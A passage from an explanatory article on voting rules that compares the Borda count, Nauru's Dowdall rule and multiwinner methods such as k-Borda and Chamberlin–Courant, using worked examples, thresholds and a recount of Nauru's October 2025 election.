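| Block three candidates | 87.5% | 60% | 100% | 50% |

Under plurality, a majority with one favourite elects it, but a majority with several may split its first-place votes and lose to a smaller group united behind one candidate. Under the Borda count, the share of voters needed to guarantee that one of the favourites wins falls as the number of favourites rises, because a voter who prefers one of them still gives the others plenty of points. With ten candidates, that share is smaller under Borda than under plurality once the group has four or more favourites.

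Anti-plurality has the opposite weakness. A tenth of the voters can keep out one candidate by ranking that candidate last. But if they dislike three candidates equally, they may rank only one or two of them last, and another of the three may win. Earlier studies concluded that anti-plurality protected minorities best, but they considered only the case of one disliked candidate.

Borda can still reject both of a majority's two favourite candidates. In one of Kondratev and Nesterov's examples, 29 voters rank four candidates ABCD, 28 BACD, 22 CDAB and 21 CDBA. A and B are the top two for 57 percent of the voters, but with two favourites out of four, Borda guarantees that one of them wins only above a quota of 62.5 percent. C wins with 186 points to 165 for A, 163 for B and 86 for D. Plurality also elects C, and its quota is 66.7 percent.

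Among the rules that Kondratev and Nesterov compare, those with more majority power usually also have more veto power. Instant-runoff voting has the most of both, and plurality has the least. Borda is one of three exceptions, with relatively little majority power and a lot of veto power. The others are Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, and the proportional veto core, which lets any group of voters block a share of the candidates roughly equal to its share of the electorate. Kondratev and Nesterov conclude that these three are perhaps the best rules for protecting minorities, because a majority has difficulty imposing its favourite and voters can more easily block candidates they dislike.

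Borda gives minorities only limited protection, however. Its veto quotas are never below one half, so no minority can be sure of blocking a candidate by ranking that candidate last. A minority can influence which of the majority's well-liked candidates wins, but this depends on the majority's lower choices. In the example with 55 and 45 voters, the minority elects B only because the majority ranks B second. If the 55 had voted ACB, A would have won with 110 points to 100 for C and 90 for B. Kondratev and Nesterov themselves recommend Black's rule to societies that care about minority rights, and that rule always elects a majority favourite whenever there is one.

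### What does "consensus" mean?

XYZ Homework's *Math in Society*, which discusses the same vote on a conference city, notes that people sometimes call the Borda count "consensus-based" and suggests that Tacoma is probably the best compromise. Consensus here means a high average rank, which a city can have without unanimous support and even if some voters object to it.

Borda scores also measure how close voters are to unanimously ranking a candidate first. *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (2026) recounts a 1979 result by Farkas and Nitzan that the Borda winner is the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighboring names to reach the top of every ballot. *Distance rationalization of social rules* (2016) gives a candidate's Borda score as (m − 1)n − K, where m is the number of candidates, n the number of voters and K the number of swaps the candidate needs.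 In the example with 55 and 45 voters, A needs two swaps on each of 45 ballots, or 90, while B needs one on each of 55 ballots, or 55. Subtracting these from 200 gives scores of 110 for A and 145 for B.

The result depends on counting swaps. If one instead counts the ballots that would have to change, however large the change, the plurality winner is closest to a unanimous first choice. A needs 45 changed ballots and B needs 55, so the majority favourite is also the consensus candidate. Dodgson's rule, described in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), counts the swaps needed to make a candidate the Condorcet winner. A needs none, because A already is one. All three rules choose the candidate closest to agreement, but they measure agreement differently.

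A high average rank can also hide a lot of opposition:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | A | B | C |
| 25 | A | C | B |
| 24 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

A wins the Borda count with 102 points to 99 for each rival, although 49 of the 100 voters rank A last. Only 25 rank B last, so B would be the better choice if consensus meant having few opponents.

At the other extreme, the Borda winner may be nobody's first choice:

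| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | D | B | C |
| 35 | B | D | C | A |
| 25 | C | D | A | B |

D gets 200 points, A and B get 145 each, and C gets 110. With three candidates, a candidate with no first places cannot win outright, because even if every voter ranked that candidate second, their score would only equal the average.

### Bland candidates or broad popularity?

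D illustrates a common complaint about the Borda count, that a politician who has taken no difficult positions may collect second places from every side and defeat rivals with committed supporters. Reilly writes that the method tends to elect the most broadly supported or "the least unpopular" candidate. The second description is much less flattering, but a Borda score does not show which one fits the winner. A second place may express real approval or only a worse opinion of everyone below, and it earns the same points either way. A candidate whom half the voters rank first and half rank third also gets as many points as one whom everybody ranks second.

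Being inoffensive isn't enough to win. A candidate whom every voter ranks exactly in the middle gets the average score and can at best tie. Winning outright takes an above-average score, which is easier to get against extreme or incompetent rivals.

Supporters of majority comparisons cannot object to D either, because D is also the Condorcet winner, beating A by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35 and C by 75 to 25. The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett points out in his foreword to Emerson's *Designing an All-Inclusive Democracy* (2007) that if two extreme proposals divide the first preferences, a compromise may win every one-to-one contest despite having the fewest first preferences. The complaint is specific to Borda only when the method passes over someone whom a majority prefers.

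Dummett defends Borda in those cases too. He imagines 35 people choosing among seven options. Nineteen rank A first and B second, while sixteen rank B first and A last. The Borda scores are 114 for A and 191 for B. Dummett thinks B is the fairer choice, because the majority loses little by getting B and the minority would lose a lot by getting A. He takes the number of options ranked between A and B as evidence of how strongly people feel, though he admits this evidence may be imperfect. B also has strong support, since sixteen people rank it first and everyone else ranks it second.

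In a 1997 book that Reilly quotes, Dummett argues that Borda helps moderate candidates far more than plurality or instant-runoff voting does, and hurts those at either extreme. "What it favours is widespread popularity," he writes, adding that this may differ from the support of the median voter, the one in the middle of the political spectrum. Reilly also cites a 1987 game-theoretic study by Cox, which found that candidates competing under Borda should move toward the median voter's position, if there is one. This finding supports Dummett's claim about moderates, but it also supports a criticism of Borda, since candidates who all move to the center leave voters with less to choose between.

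Some of Borda's advocates see its whole purpose as choosing a winner whom all sides can tolerate. Emerson, who works at the de Borda Institute in Belfast, blames two-way majority votes for deepening conflicts in places such as Northern Ireland and the former Yugoslavia. He wants parliaments to rank several options and adopt the one with the best average preference. TASC's *democracy is for everybody not just a majority* (2026) similarly argues for ranked ballots, on the grounds that voting for a single option prevents people from expressing a sincere compromise. The argument is more persuasive for a peace settlement than for an office whose holder needs committed supporters. A settlement that 45 percent of the population ranks last may not survive, even if the other 55 percent rank it first.

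## What does the Dowdall rule change, and how has it worked in Nauru?

Under the Borda count, each step down a ballot costs a candidate the same number of points. Under the Dowdall rule, the first step costs half of a first-place vote and the later ones cost much less. With ten candidates, and with first place worth 1 point under both rules, the weights are:

| Place | Borda | Dowdall | Dowdall step to the next place |
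|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.024 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.143 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.100 | – |

The Borda column is the scale from 10 down to 1, divided by 10. Last place is then worth 1/m under both rules, so the two columns are directly comparable. The Dowdall step from place j to place j + 1 is

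1/j − 1/(j + 1) = 1/(j(j + 1)).

Under the Dowdall rule, only the drops in score from first to second place and from second to third are larger than Borda's 0.1. Together they make up 74 percent of the difference between the first-place and last-place scores, compared with 22 percent under Borda.

Reilly writes that each Dowdall weight is "exponentially" smaller than the one before and compares the scheme to a geometric progression, and International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* repeats the word. This is a mistake, because exponential weights shrink by the same factor at every step. If the weights were 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a tenth place would be worth 1/512. Under Dowdall it is worth 1/10, only slightly less than the 1/9 for a ninth place. The weights form a harmonic progression, which is why *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) calls the rule "Harmonic-Borda".

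### How much is a second place worth?

Under the Dowdall rule, two second places are worth as much as one first place, as are three third places or four fourth places. Reilly uses these equivalences to explain why a trailing candidate needs so many lower places to catch up. Catching up is harder than the equivalences suggest, because on complete ballots even a last place earns points. On two ballots with five candidates, a candidate who is second on both gets 1 point, while a candidate who is first on one and last on the other gets 1.2.

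A fairer measure is how much each place gains over last place. Under the Dowdall rule with m candidates, a first place gains 1 − 1/m and a second place gains 1/2 − 1/m. The ratio is 2(m − 1)/(m − 2), so a first place is worth 4 second places with three candidates, 2.67 with five and 2.25 with ten. Under Borda, the figures are 2, 1.33 and 1.125.

The value of a given place does not depend on how many candidates stand, as *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* (2019) points out. A third place is worth a third of a vote whether there are four candidates or forty. Officials can therefore use the same values in every district, which makes the count easy to run, and no candidate's total can exceed the number of ballots. A new candidate can still change the result by pushing others down. A voter's second choice loses 1/6 of a vote if the new candidate is ranked just above it, while an eighth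 choice loses only 1/72.

### Does the rule approach plurality as the field grows?

*On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) studies scoring rules as the number of candidates grows without limit, describing each ballot position as a fraction of the way down the list. Under Borda, the halfway position always scores midway between first and last. Under Dowdall, it earns 1/6 of a vote with 11 candidates and 1/51 with 101, and keeps falling towards zero as more are added. The same happens at any other fixed fraction of the way down, so Dowdall has the same limit as plurality, where only first place earns anything.

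Under the Dowdall rule, second place is worth more relative to first as the number of candidates grows. If last place is set to 0 and first to 1, second place is worth (m − 2)/(2(m − 1)) with m candidates. That is 0.25 with three candidates, 0.375 with five and 0.44 with ten, and it approaches 0.5, whereas under plurality it is always 0. A rival whom everybody ranks second is therefore a greater threat to the leader in a larger field, and the share of first places that guarantees a majority favourite's win rises towards two thirds, compared with one half under plurality. The rule comes to resemble plurality for candidates ranked low on most ballots, but not for those usually ranked second or third.

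### Electing a candidate whom most voters rank last

Borda can never elect a Condorcet loser. The Dowdall rule gives up this protection, as a profile with 100 voters shows:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | A | B | C |
| 22 | A | C | B |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 26 | C | B | A |

Of 100 voters, 44 rank candidate A first and 56 rank A last, so A loses to both B and C by 56 to 44. A still wins under Dowdall, with 62.67 points to 61.33 for B and 59.33 for C. Under Borda, B wins with 108 points to 104 for C and 88 for A. B is also the Condorcet winner, since it beats C by 52 to 48 as well as beating A.

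With weights (1, s, 0), A scores 44 and B scores 30 + 48s, so B overtakes A when s exceeds 7/24, or about 0.29. Dowdall's 0.25 is just below that, so A stays ahead of B. The 56 voters who oppose A split their first places between B and C, and the second places B gets from C's supporters are worth too little to make up for the split.

The protection weakens further as the number of candidates grows. With three candidates, A is certain to lose once more than 7/12 of the voters, or 58 percent, rank A last. For m candidates, the threshold is (m − H)/(m − 1), where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m is the sum of the weights on a ballot. That is 68 percent with five candidates and 79 percent with ten, while Borda's threshold stays at 50 percent. With ten candidates, someone whom three quarters of the voters rank last can still win a Dowdall count, but only if nearly all the remaining voters rank that candidate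 first and the opponents split their high rankings widely among the other nine.

### A new count in four days

Desmond Dowdall, an Irishman who was Nauru's Secretary for Justice, put his scheme to the Cabinet on 19 January 1971, and the Cabinet accepted it the next day. Explanatory notes went out to the public on the 21st, the Gazette published the regulations on the 22nd, and the country voted on the 23rd. Dowdall had called the method the "Exhaustive Ballot Paper System", but ministers preferred to name it after him. The dates come from the Supreme Court of Nauru's *In re the Electoral Act 1965-1973* (1977), which decided a challenge to the system.

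The electoral law Nauru had inherited from Australia prescribed an instant runoff. In a two-seat district, officials filled the first seat this way, then went back to all the ballots, transferred the winner's ballots to their next choices and repeated the eliminations. However, the returns for the January 1968 election list quotas, so Nauru may have used the single transferable vote that year. In that proportional method, candidates win by reaching a quota, which is a set number of votes, and their surplus votes pass to other candidates.

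According to Reilly, official records describe Dowdall's change as a simplification that removed the transfers. The law's counting rules also covered at most two seats, although since 1970 it had provided for four in Ubenide and two in each of the other seven districts. Reilly could not establish whether Dowdall had read about Borda or had come up with the method on his own.

One of the thirteen losing candidates in Ubenide went to court after the November 1977 election. His lawyer argued that the constitution allowed each elector only one vote. In a parliament without parties, he said, a single vote was the only way for large groups with similar interests to win representation. He also argued that the Cabinet's power to regulate the "counting" of votes did not include giving them different values. Finally, he argued that the regulations had never come into force because the Cabinet had not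 published a starting date in the Gazette.

Chief Justice Thompson rejected all three arguments. He noted that a district would fill only one of its seats if every elector had one vote and all of them chose the same candidate. He read "counting" to include giving votes a value, and he treated the missing notice as a harmless omission, since four parliaments had already passed laws after elections under the system. He found the method "fair, just and certain". This settled whether the system was lawful but barely addressed the lawyer's complaint that a rule which counts every ballot towards every seat may leave a large minority with none. The case number and one published version date the ruling to 1977, before the election in dispute, but the signed original from the Supreme Court of Nauru is dated 3 March 1978.

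### The law and the ballot today

The Electoral Act 2016 keeps Dowdall's scoring values. Voters must number every candidate, but a ballot with one blank square is still valid, and the candidate left blank counts as the last choice. The two, three or four candidates with the highest totals win, depending on the district. The Act keeps the instant runoff for by-elections, so a district can elect a member by one method and the replacement by another.

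The 1971 regulations broke ties by lot. Under the provisions that International IDEA quotes, officials now first subtract the value each tied candidate received from last-place rankings, then from second-last-place rankings and so on, and draw lots only if the candidates are still tied. Nauru's *Electoral (Amendment) Act 2019* added an automatic recount whenever a candidate loses by a quarter of one percent of the valid votes or less. The Parliament of Nauru's *Certification of Acts* (2025) records a further amendment in January 2025, and Parliament passed another that was certified in May. The totals from October 2025 still match the weights, so neither 2025 amendment changed them.

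The official results convert the fractions to decimals. For example, the Nauru Electoral Commission's *2022 Parliamentary Election* (2022) lists Evi Agir with 158.041 votes from the 798 valid ballots in Aiwo. Officials calculated the 2025 totals from exact fractions and rounded only at the end, which avoided the small errors that would have built up from counting every third place as 0.333.

Voters seem to have little trouble ranking every candidate. International IDEA's *Total vote* lists 8,380 ballots cast in October 2025, and its *Invalid votes* lists 1.77 percent as invalid. The invalid share was about 1 percent in the three districts with five candidates and 2.8 percent in Ubenide, which had twelve. These figures include people who might not have voted if it were optional, because Nauru has compulsory voting, which Reilly traces to Australian practice.

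### Recounting the election of October 2025

Sixty candidates, all independents, stood for 19 seats in eight districts. The Nauru Electoral Commission put the results online, as RNZ's *Nauru election results* (2025) reported, and they include the number of voters who put each candidate in each place. A recount under any scoring rule needs nothing more. These are the figures for Buada, a district with 488 valid ballots and two seats, with Borda scores added on the scale from 4 to 0:

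| Candidate | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Dowdall | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadlog Bernicke | 219 | 130 | 36 | 47 | 56 | 318.950 | 1,385 |
| Bingham Agir | 112 | 72 | 38 | 38 | 228 | 215.767 | 778 |
| Jansen Agir | 44 | 134 | 154 | 108 | 48 | 198.933 | 994 |
| Hero Kephas | 47 | 96 | 174 | 84 | 87 | 191.400 | 908 |
| Dixon Adam | 66 | 56 | 86 | 211 | 69 | 189.217 | 815 |

Bernicke and Bingham Agir won the seats and had the most first-place votes. Under Borda, Bingham Agir would have come last of the five candidates, and Jansen Agir would have taken the second seat.

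The two rules rank the candidates differently because the drop in weight from each place to the next is different. Bingham Agir leads Jansen Agir by 68 in first places and by 6 in top-two places, but trails by 110 in top-three places and by 180 in top-four places. Dowdall multiplies these differences by 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20, which gives 34 + 1 − 9.2 − 9, a lead of 16.8 votes for Bingham Agir. Borda multiplies each of them by 1, which gives Jansen Agir a lead of 216 points. Bingham Agir's Borda score is also below the average of 976, so Bingham Agir, the second member for Buada, cannot have been the district's Condorcet winner. The totals for each place do not show who beat whom, so we cannot tell whether Bingham Agir was the Condorcet loser.

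Recounting all eight districts in the same way changes who wins the last seat in some of them. Plurality here means that the candidates with the most first-place rankings fill the seats.

| District | Seats | Plurality | Dowdall (actual) | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boe | 2 | Emiu and Hunt tie | Wanganeen Emiu | Wanganeen Emiu |
| Buada | 2 | Bingham Agir | Bingham Agir | Jansen Agir |
| Ubenide | 4 | Vyko Adeang | Ranin Akua | George Gioura |
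| Yaren | 2 | Isabella Dageago | Isabella Dageago | Hunter Itaia |

All three rules elect the same people in the other four districts. Borda therefore matches the actual result for 16 of the 19 seats, and plurality matches it for 17, with one more tied.

In Ubenide, each rule elects a different fourth member. Akua won the seat under Dowdall with only 130 first places, the sixth most, but 378 third places. Gioura, who was eighth under Dowdall, would have beaten Akua under Borda by 9,549 points to 9,500. In Boe, Wanganeen Emiu and the sitting member, Martin Hunt, each had 176 first places, and Emiu won the seat by 9.7 votes because of extra second and third places. Borda would almost have changed the result in Anabar too. Pyon Deiye won the second seat there by 120 votes, but would have kept it under Borda by only 20 points, because 261 of the 723 voters ranked Deiye last.

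### Did voters rank the candidates sincerely?

These recounts assume that voters would have filled in the same ballots under another rule. The results from Ubenide give a reason to doubt it. For every place from third to twelfth, a different candidate has a sharp peak:

| Place | Candidate | Voters in this place | One place higher | One place lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ranin Akua | 378 | 124 | 81 |
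| 4 | Russ Kun | 371 | 185 | 107 |
| 5 | George Gioura | 332 | 128 | 184 |
| 6 | Vyko Adeang | 258 | 101 | 93 |
| 7 | Benedict Abouke | 362 | 216 | 176 |
| 8 | Sherlock Denuga | 338 | 155 | 148 |
| 9 | Maximillian Kun | 302 | 150 | 153 |
| 10 | Abednego Dongobir | 370 | 244 | 200 |
| 11 | Gregor Garoa | 233 | 137 | 40 |
| 12 | Wawani Dowiyogo | 447 | 113 | – |

Voters choosing independently would be very unlikely to produce ten such peaks, one for each place. The most likely explanation is that a group of voters, perhaps 150 of the 1,707, copied one list, although place totals can't prove that the same people produced every peak. The order isn't alphabetical, and the two names missing from the table, David Adeang and Reagan Aliklik, were the most common first and second choices. They won the four seats along with Akua and Russ Kun, who were third and fourth on the list.

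If 150 voters did copy the list, it may have decided the last seat. Each copy gives Akua 1/3 of a vote and Vyko Adeang 1/6, so 150 copies would add 25 votes to Akua's lead over Adeang, more than the winning margin of 18.8. Some of those voters might have preferred Akua without any list. Gioura's win in the Borda recount also depends partly on the peak at fifth place, and a list written for a Borda election might have had a less threatening candidate there.

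Other districts show a weaker sign of the same thing. In Boe, 321 of the 910 voters ranked Samvic Namaduk second, though only 10 ranked him first. Nobody else had more than 182 second places. Voters who want to help one candidate have a reason to rank someone with no chance second, because half a vote for a serious rival could keep their favourite from winning a seat. In Anetan, Fabian Ika had the third-highest number of first places and by far the most last places, 324 of 821. Both patterns could come from tactics, but sincere rankings could easily look like this in districts where family and tribe influence many votes. Namaduk might be a popular second choice and Ika a divisive candidate.

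Reilly reported in 2002 that he knew of no damaging strategic voting in Nauru's general elections, but also of "precious little evidence for its absence". He thought it unlikely on a large scale because voters would need too much information and coordination. A shared list removes much of that difficulty, since voters can simply copy the numbers. Voters who copied a list or ranked tactically may have filled the lower places without regard to merit. The Borda column of the recount depends much more on those places than the plurality column does, so it is less reliable.

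### Is the system more majoritarian than Borda's?

Reilly calls the Nauruan system "much more majoritarian than a standard Borda count". He is right about a majority with a single favourite, which can guarantee that candidate's win with a smaller share of the voters than under Borda. But a majority that wants to keep a candidate out by ranking them last needs a larger share than under Borda.

His reason is that lower places rarely earn a broadly liked candidate enough points to overtake a leader with many first places. The 2025 results support this, at least for two of the three seats that Borda would have changed. But the leader in first places may not have a majority. Bingham Agir had 23 percent of the first places in Buada and Dageago had 30 percent in Yaren, and both would have lost under Borda to candidates with fewer first places but better average ranks. Only one candidate in the country,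 Maverick Eoe in Anabar, had a majority of first places (402 of 723), and Eoe wins under all three rules. "Closer to plurality" would describe the system better than "more majoritarian", since plurality can also elect a minority's favourite whom most voters oppose.

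## What happens when k-Borda fills several seats?

The Borda recounts of Nauru's districts gave each district's seats to the candidates with the highest Borda scores. This is k-Borda, where k is the number of seats. The number of seats does not change how candidates are scored.

Despite its name, k-Borda awards points beyond the top k places, whereas Bloc voting on ranked ballots stops at place k. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (Lieberman and Jones, 2026) defines both rules. With six candidates and three seats, the k-Borda weights are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the Bloc weights are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. A candidate whom everybody ranks fourth therefore earns 2 points per ballot under k-Borda and nothing under Bloc. Kiribati used another scheme, with room for only four names on the ballot.

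### Sixty percent of the voters, all of the seats

Suppose six candidates compete for three seats and the voters form two blocs. Sixty percent rank A1, A2 and A3 above B1, B2 and B3, and 40 percent rank the B candidates above the A candidates. Within each group of three, each bloc's voters use every order equally often. A bloc then gives each of its own candidates an average of (5 + 4 + 3)/3 = 4 points and each rival an average of (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1 point. Each A candidate averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 points per voter, and each B candidate averages 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The larger bloc wins all three seats, and it would do so with any majority, even 51 percent.

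The result changes if the voters within each bloc agree on an order. In the last column of this table, the larger bloc ranks the candidates A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, and the smaller bloc ranks them B1, B2, B3, A1, A2, A3.

| Candidate | Points per voter, mixed orders | Points per voter, one list per bloc |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| A2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| A3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| B1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| B2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
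| B3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Now A1, B1 and A2 win, a proportional result of two seats to one. The blocs are the same size as before, and no voter has switched sides. Under k-Borda, a majority wins every seat when its supporters like all its candidates about equally, but it can lose a seat when they all prefer the same one.

### How large can a group be and still win nothing?

The threshold of exclusion is the largest share of voters a group can have and still win no seat. Bernard Grofman, Scott Feld and Jon Fraenkel worked it out for scoring rules with any number of seats. For k-Borda it is

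(2m − k − 1) / (3m − k − 1).

To derive it, suppose a share x of the voters all rank candidate A first. They don't know which rivals their opponents will back, so they spread the other places evenly among the remaining m − 1 candidates. On their ballots, A gets m − 1 points and each rival averages (m − 2)/2, so A leads each rival by an average of m/2.

The other voters want to keep A out. They rank A last and put k rivals in the top k places, using every order equally often. Each of these rivals averages m − (k + 1)/2 points on the opponents' ballots, or (2m − k − 1)/2, and A gets nothing. A ties with all k rivals when the two leads cancel out:

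x · m/2 = (1 − x) · (2m − k − 1)/2.

Solving for x gives the threshold. Above it, at least one of the k rivals must finish behind A, whatever the opponents do.

The same steps work for the Dowdall rule. If Hj is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/j, A's average lead on the group's ballots is (m − Hm)/(m − 1), and the rivals' lead on the opponents' ballots is Hk/k − 1/m. The threshold is the rivals' lead divided by the sum of the two leads.

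| Candidates | Seats | Borda | Dowdall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 62.5% | 54.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 60.0% | 45.1% |
| 6 | 4 | 53.8% | 33.3% |
| 12 | 1 | 64.7% | 53.1% |
| 12 | 2 | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| 12 | 4 | 61.3% | 35.1% |
| No limit | 1 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| No limit | 2 | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| No limit | 4 | 66.7% | 34.2% |

Extra seats hardly help a minority under Borda. In a large field, second, third and fourth place are worth almost as much as first, so the minority's opponents can give four candidates nearly as many points each as they could give one. Under Dowdall, the top place is worth 1 point, the top two average 0.75 and the top four average 0.52, so the opponents give each candidate fewer points on average as they try to win more seats. Even under Dowdall, a minority needs far more than the fifth of the votes that would guarantee it one of four seats under a proportional method.

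In the election with six candidates and three seats, the thresholds are 57.1 percent for Borda and 38.5 percent for Dowdall, so a bloc of 40 percent can win a seat under Dowdall but not under Borda. Suppose the voters in this bloc all rank B1 first and spread their other places evenly, while the other 60 percent rank their own three candidates, the A candidates, first in mixed order and B1 last. Under Dowdall, B1 gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.50 points per voter. Each A candidate averages 0.6 × 0.611 from the larger bloc plus 0.4 × 0.29 from the smaller one, or about 0.483, so B1 wins a seat. Under Borda, B1 gets 2.0 points per voter and each A candidate gets 3.2, so B1 wins no seat.

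The Borda threshold falls if a group has several candidates, because its opponents cannot rank all of them last. With three candidates on each side in this election, the threshold drops to one half, which is still too high for the 40 percent to reach.

### Coordinated ballots

These thresholds assume that both sides organize their votes. If the 40 percent go back to ranking B1, B2 and B3 in mixed order, and the larger bloc also mixes the order within each group of three, each B candidate averages 0.37 points under Dowdall and each A candidate 0.45, so the smaller bloc wins no seats even though it is above the threshold. The guarantee discussed earlier for a majority that does not coordinate is harder to reach for the same reason.

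Janson (2018), in *Thresholds Quantifying Proportionality Criteria for Election Methods*, calculates how much coordination matters under the Dowdall weights when voters may list only their own party's candidates. For a district with four seats, his formulas give these shares:

| Seats the group wants | Every party's voters copy one list | Only the group copies one list, and its opponents coordinate | Both sides coordinate |
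|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 65.8% |

The Dowdall rule gives fully proportional results in the column where each party's voters all submit the same list. If a party has v voters, its candidates get v, v/2, v/3 and so on. D'Hondt's method, a common proportional system for sharing out seats between party lists, uses these same numbers to decide which party gets the next seat.

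A party whose voters all submit the same list can do very badly against better-organized opponents. Suppose that four seats are being filled and 54 of 100 voters submit the same list, while the other 46 rank three candidates in evenly mixed order. The larger party's top candidate gets 54 points, but its second gets only 27. The three opponents average 0.611 points per ballot, so each gets about 28, and the larger party wins only one seat. If its voters had also ranked three candidates in evenly mixed order, each would have got about 33 points and the party would have won three seats. But a party with less than 55.1 percent of the vote cannot be sure of three, because the opponents could have backed only two candidates, who would have got 34.5 points each and left the party with two seats. Voters therefore need to know both their own strength and their opponents' plans.

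### Scoring whole committees

A different approach is to score every possible committee of k candidates and elect the best one. Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018), in *Committee Scoring Rules*, study the rules that work this way. Each ballot gives a committee points according to the places of its members, the points are added over all ballots, and the highest total wins. Call the members' places on a ballot i1, i2, ..., ik, from the best-placed member down. Five rules from this family produce the following results in the election with blocs of 60 and 40 percent and mixed orders:

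| Rule | Points a ballot gives a committee | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Single non-transferable vote | 1 if the committee includes the voter's first choice | 3–0 |
| Bloc | 1 for each member in the voter's top k | 3–0 |
| k-Borda | (m − i1) + (m − i2) + ... + (m − ik) | 3–0 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | m − i1 | 2–1 |
| Harmonic-Borda | (m − i1) + (m − i2)/2 + ... + (m − ik)/k | 2–1 |

Under the single non-transferable vote, Bloc and k-Borda, a committee's total score is the sum of its members' individual scores. A candidate therefore adds the same amount to the total whether or not the candidate's supporters already have another favorite on the committee.

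The Chamberlin–Courant rule counts only the committee member each voter ranks highest, and treats that member as the voter's representative. A committee of three A candidates scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 points per voter. Replacing one of them with a B candidate lowers the larger bloc's average only slightly, since two-thirds of its voters still have their first choice on the committee and the rest have their second. The smaller bloc's average rises from 2 to 4, and the committee's score rises to 4.4. Replacing another A candidate with a B candidate would lower the score to 4.27.

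Harmonic-Borda is a compromise between k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant. It counts a voter's Borda points for every committee member, but divides the points for the voter's second-favorite member by two, the third by three, and so on. Under this rule, a committee of two A candidates and one B candidate beats three A candidates by 5.98 to 5.8. Other writers use the same name for the Dowdall rule, which gives one point for first place on the ballot, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on.

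k-Borda is much easier to count than the last two rules, because officials only have to sort the candidates by score. Choosing 20 members from 200 candidates allows more than 10^27 committees, and no fast method is known that always finds the best one under Chamberlin–Courant or Harmonic-Borda.

### What happens when another seat is added?

Since Borda scores do not depend on k, adding a seat under k-Borda brings in the next candidate on the list and removes nobody. This property is called committee monotonicity. Bloc lacks it, as the earlier example with 100 voters and three candidates shows. With one seat, Bloc elects A, who had the most first places. With two seats, it counts first and second places together, and A loses because A had the fewest in total.

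Chamberlin–Courant can also drop a winner when a seat is added. In the earlier four-candidate example, D was the second choice of all 100 voters, while 40 put A first, 35 B and 25 C. With one seat, the rule is the same as the Borda count and elects D. With two seats, it elects A and B, the favorites of the two largest groups, who together score 250 points, against 240 for A and D.

In *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015), Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues argue that committee monotonicity is essential for shortlists. If a university decides to interview six applicants instead of five, the original five should still get interviews. The property matters less for a parliament, where adding seats might reasonably change which members best represent the voters as a group.

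Faliszewski and colleagues prove that a committee scoring rule guarantees that nobody loses a place when the committee grows if and only if it gives each candidate a separate score that doesn't depend on the number of seats. k-Borda and the single non-transferable vote both do this. No committee scoring rule can therefore offer this guarantee and also take account of how well the members complement one another.

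### Which candidates does each rule choose?

Elkind, Skowron and colleagues (2019) compared several rules by simulation in *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?* They placed 200 voters and 200 candidates on a plane, whose two dimensions might stand for opinions on taxation and immigration. Voters ranked the candidates by distance, nearest first, and each rule chose 20 winners. They ran 10,000 elections for each rule under each of four distributions of voters and candidates, and recorded where the winners were.

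k-Borda consistently chose a tight cluster near the center. Its winners resembled one another, and few voters ranked any of them near the bottom. The single transferable vote, the quota method described earlier, spread its winners in much the same way as the voters. Harmonic-Borda covered the central area fairly evenly and left out candidates with extreme positions. Chamberlin–Courant spread its winners widely too, though it favored some areas near the edges, where candidates had fewer close competitors.

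The team also divided the plane into quarters, counted the winners in each, and calculated how much the four counts varied. High variation suggests that some quarters have too many winners and others too few.

| Rule | Voters spread evenly over a square | Voters in four clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin–Courant | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Harmonic-Borda | 1.32 | 1.29 |
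| Single non-transferable vote | 3.29 | 2.79 |
| k-Borda | 4.61 | 3.65 |
| Bloc | 17.79 | 9.66 |

Elkind and colleagues think k-Borda's high figure is misleading. k-Borda's winners are all near the point where the quarters meet, so a small shift can move several of them into a different quarter without changing the committee's politics much. Bloc's figure reflects a real problem, because its committees were often lopsided. When most voters were near the center, Bloc elected fewer candidates from the very center than from the ring around it, because the many central candidates competed for the same top-20 places and took points from each other.

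The single non-transferable vote shows that judging a rule by its average can be misleading. Across 10,000 elections, its winners matched the distribution of voters very closely. In any one election, however, they tended to come from places that happened to have many voters and few candidates, so a region might have several winners or none.

The simulations support k-Borda for shortlists and count against it for parliaments. They assume that candidates are spread out like the voters, which leaves plenty of moderates to choose from. The blocs of 60 and 40 percent have no moderate candidates, so k-Borda elects the larger bloc's whole team rather than a centrist committee.

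### Proportionality with and without parties

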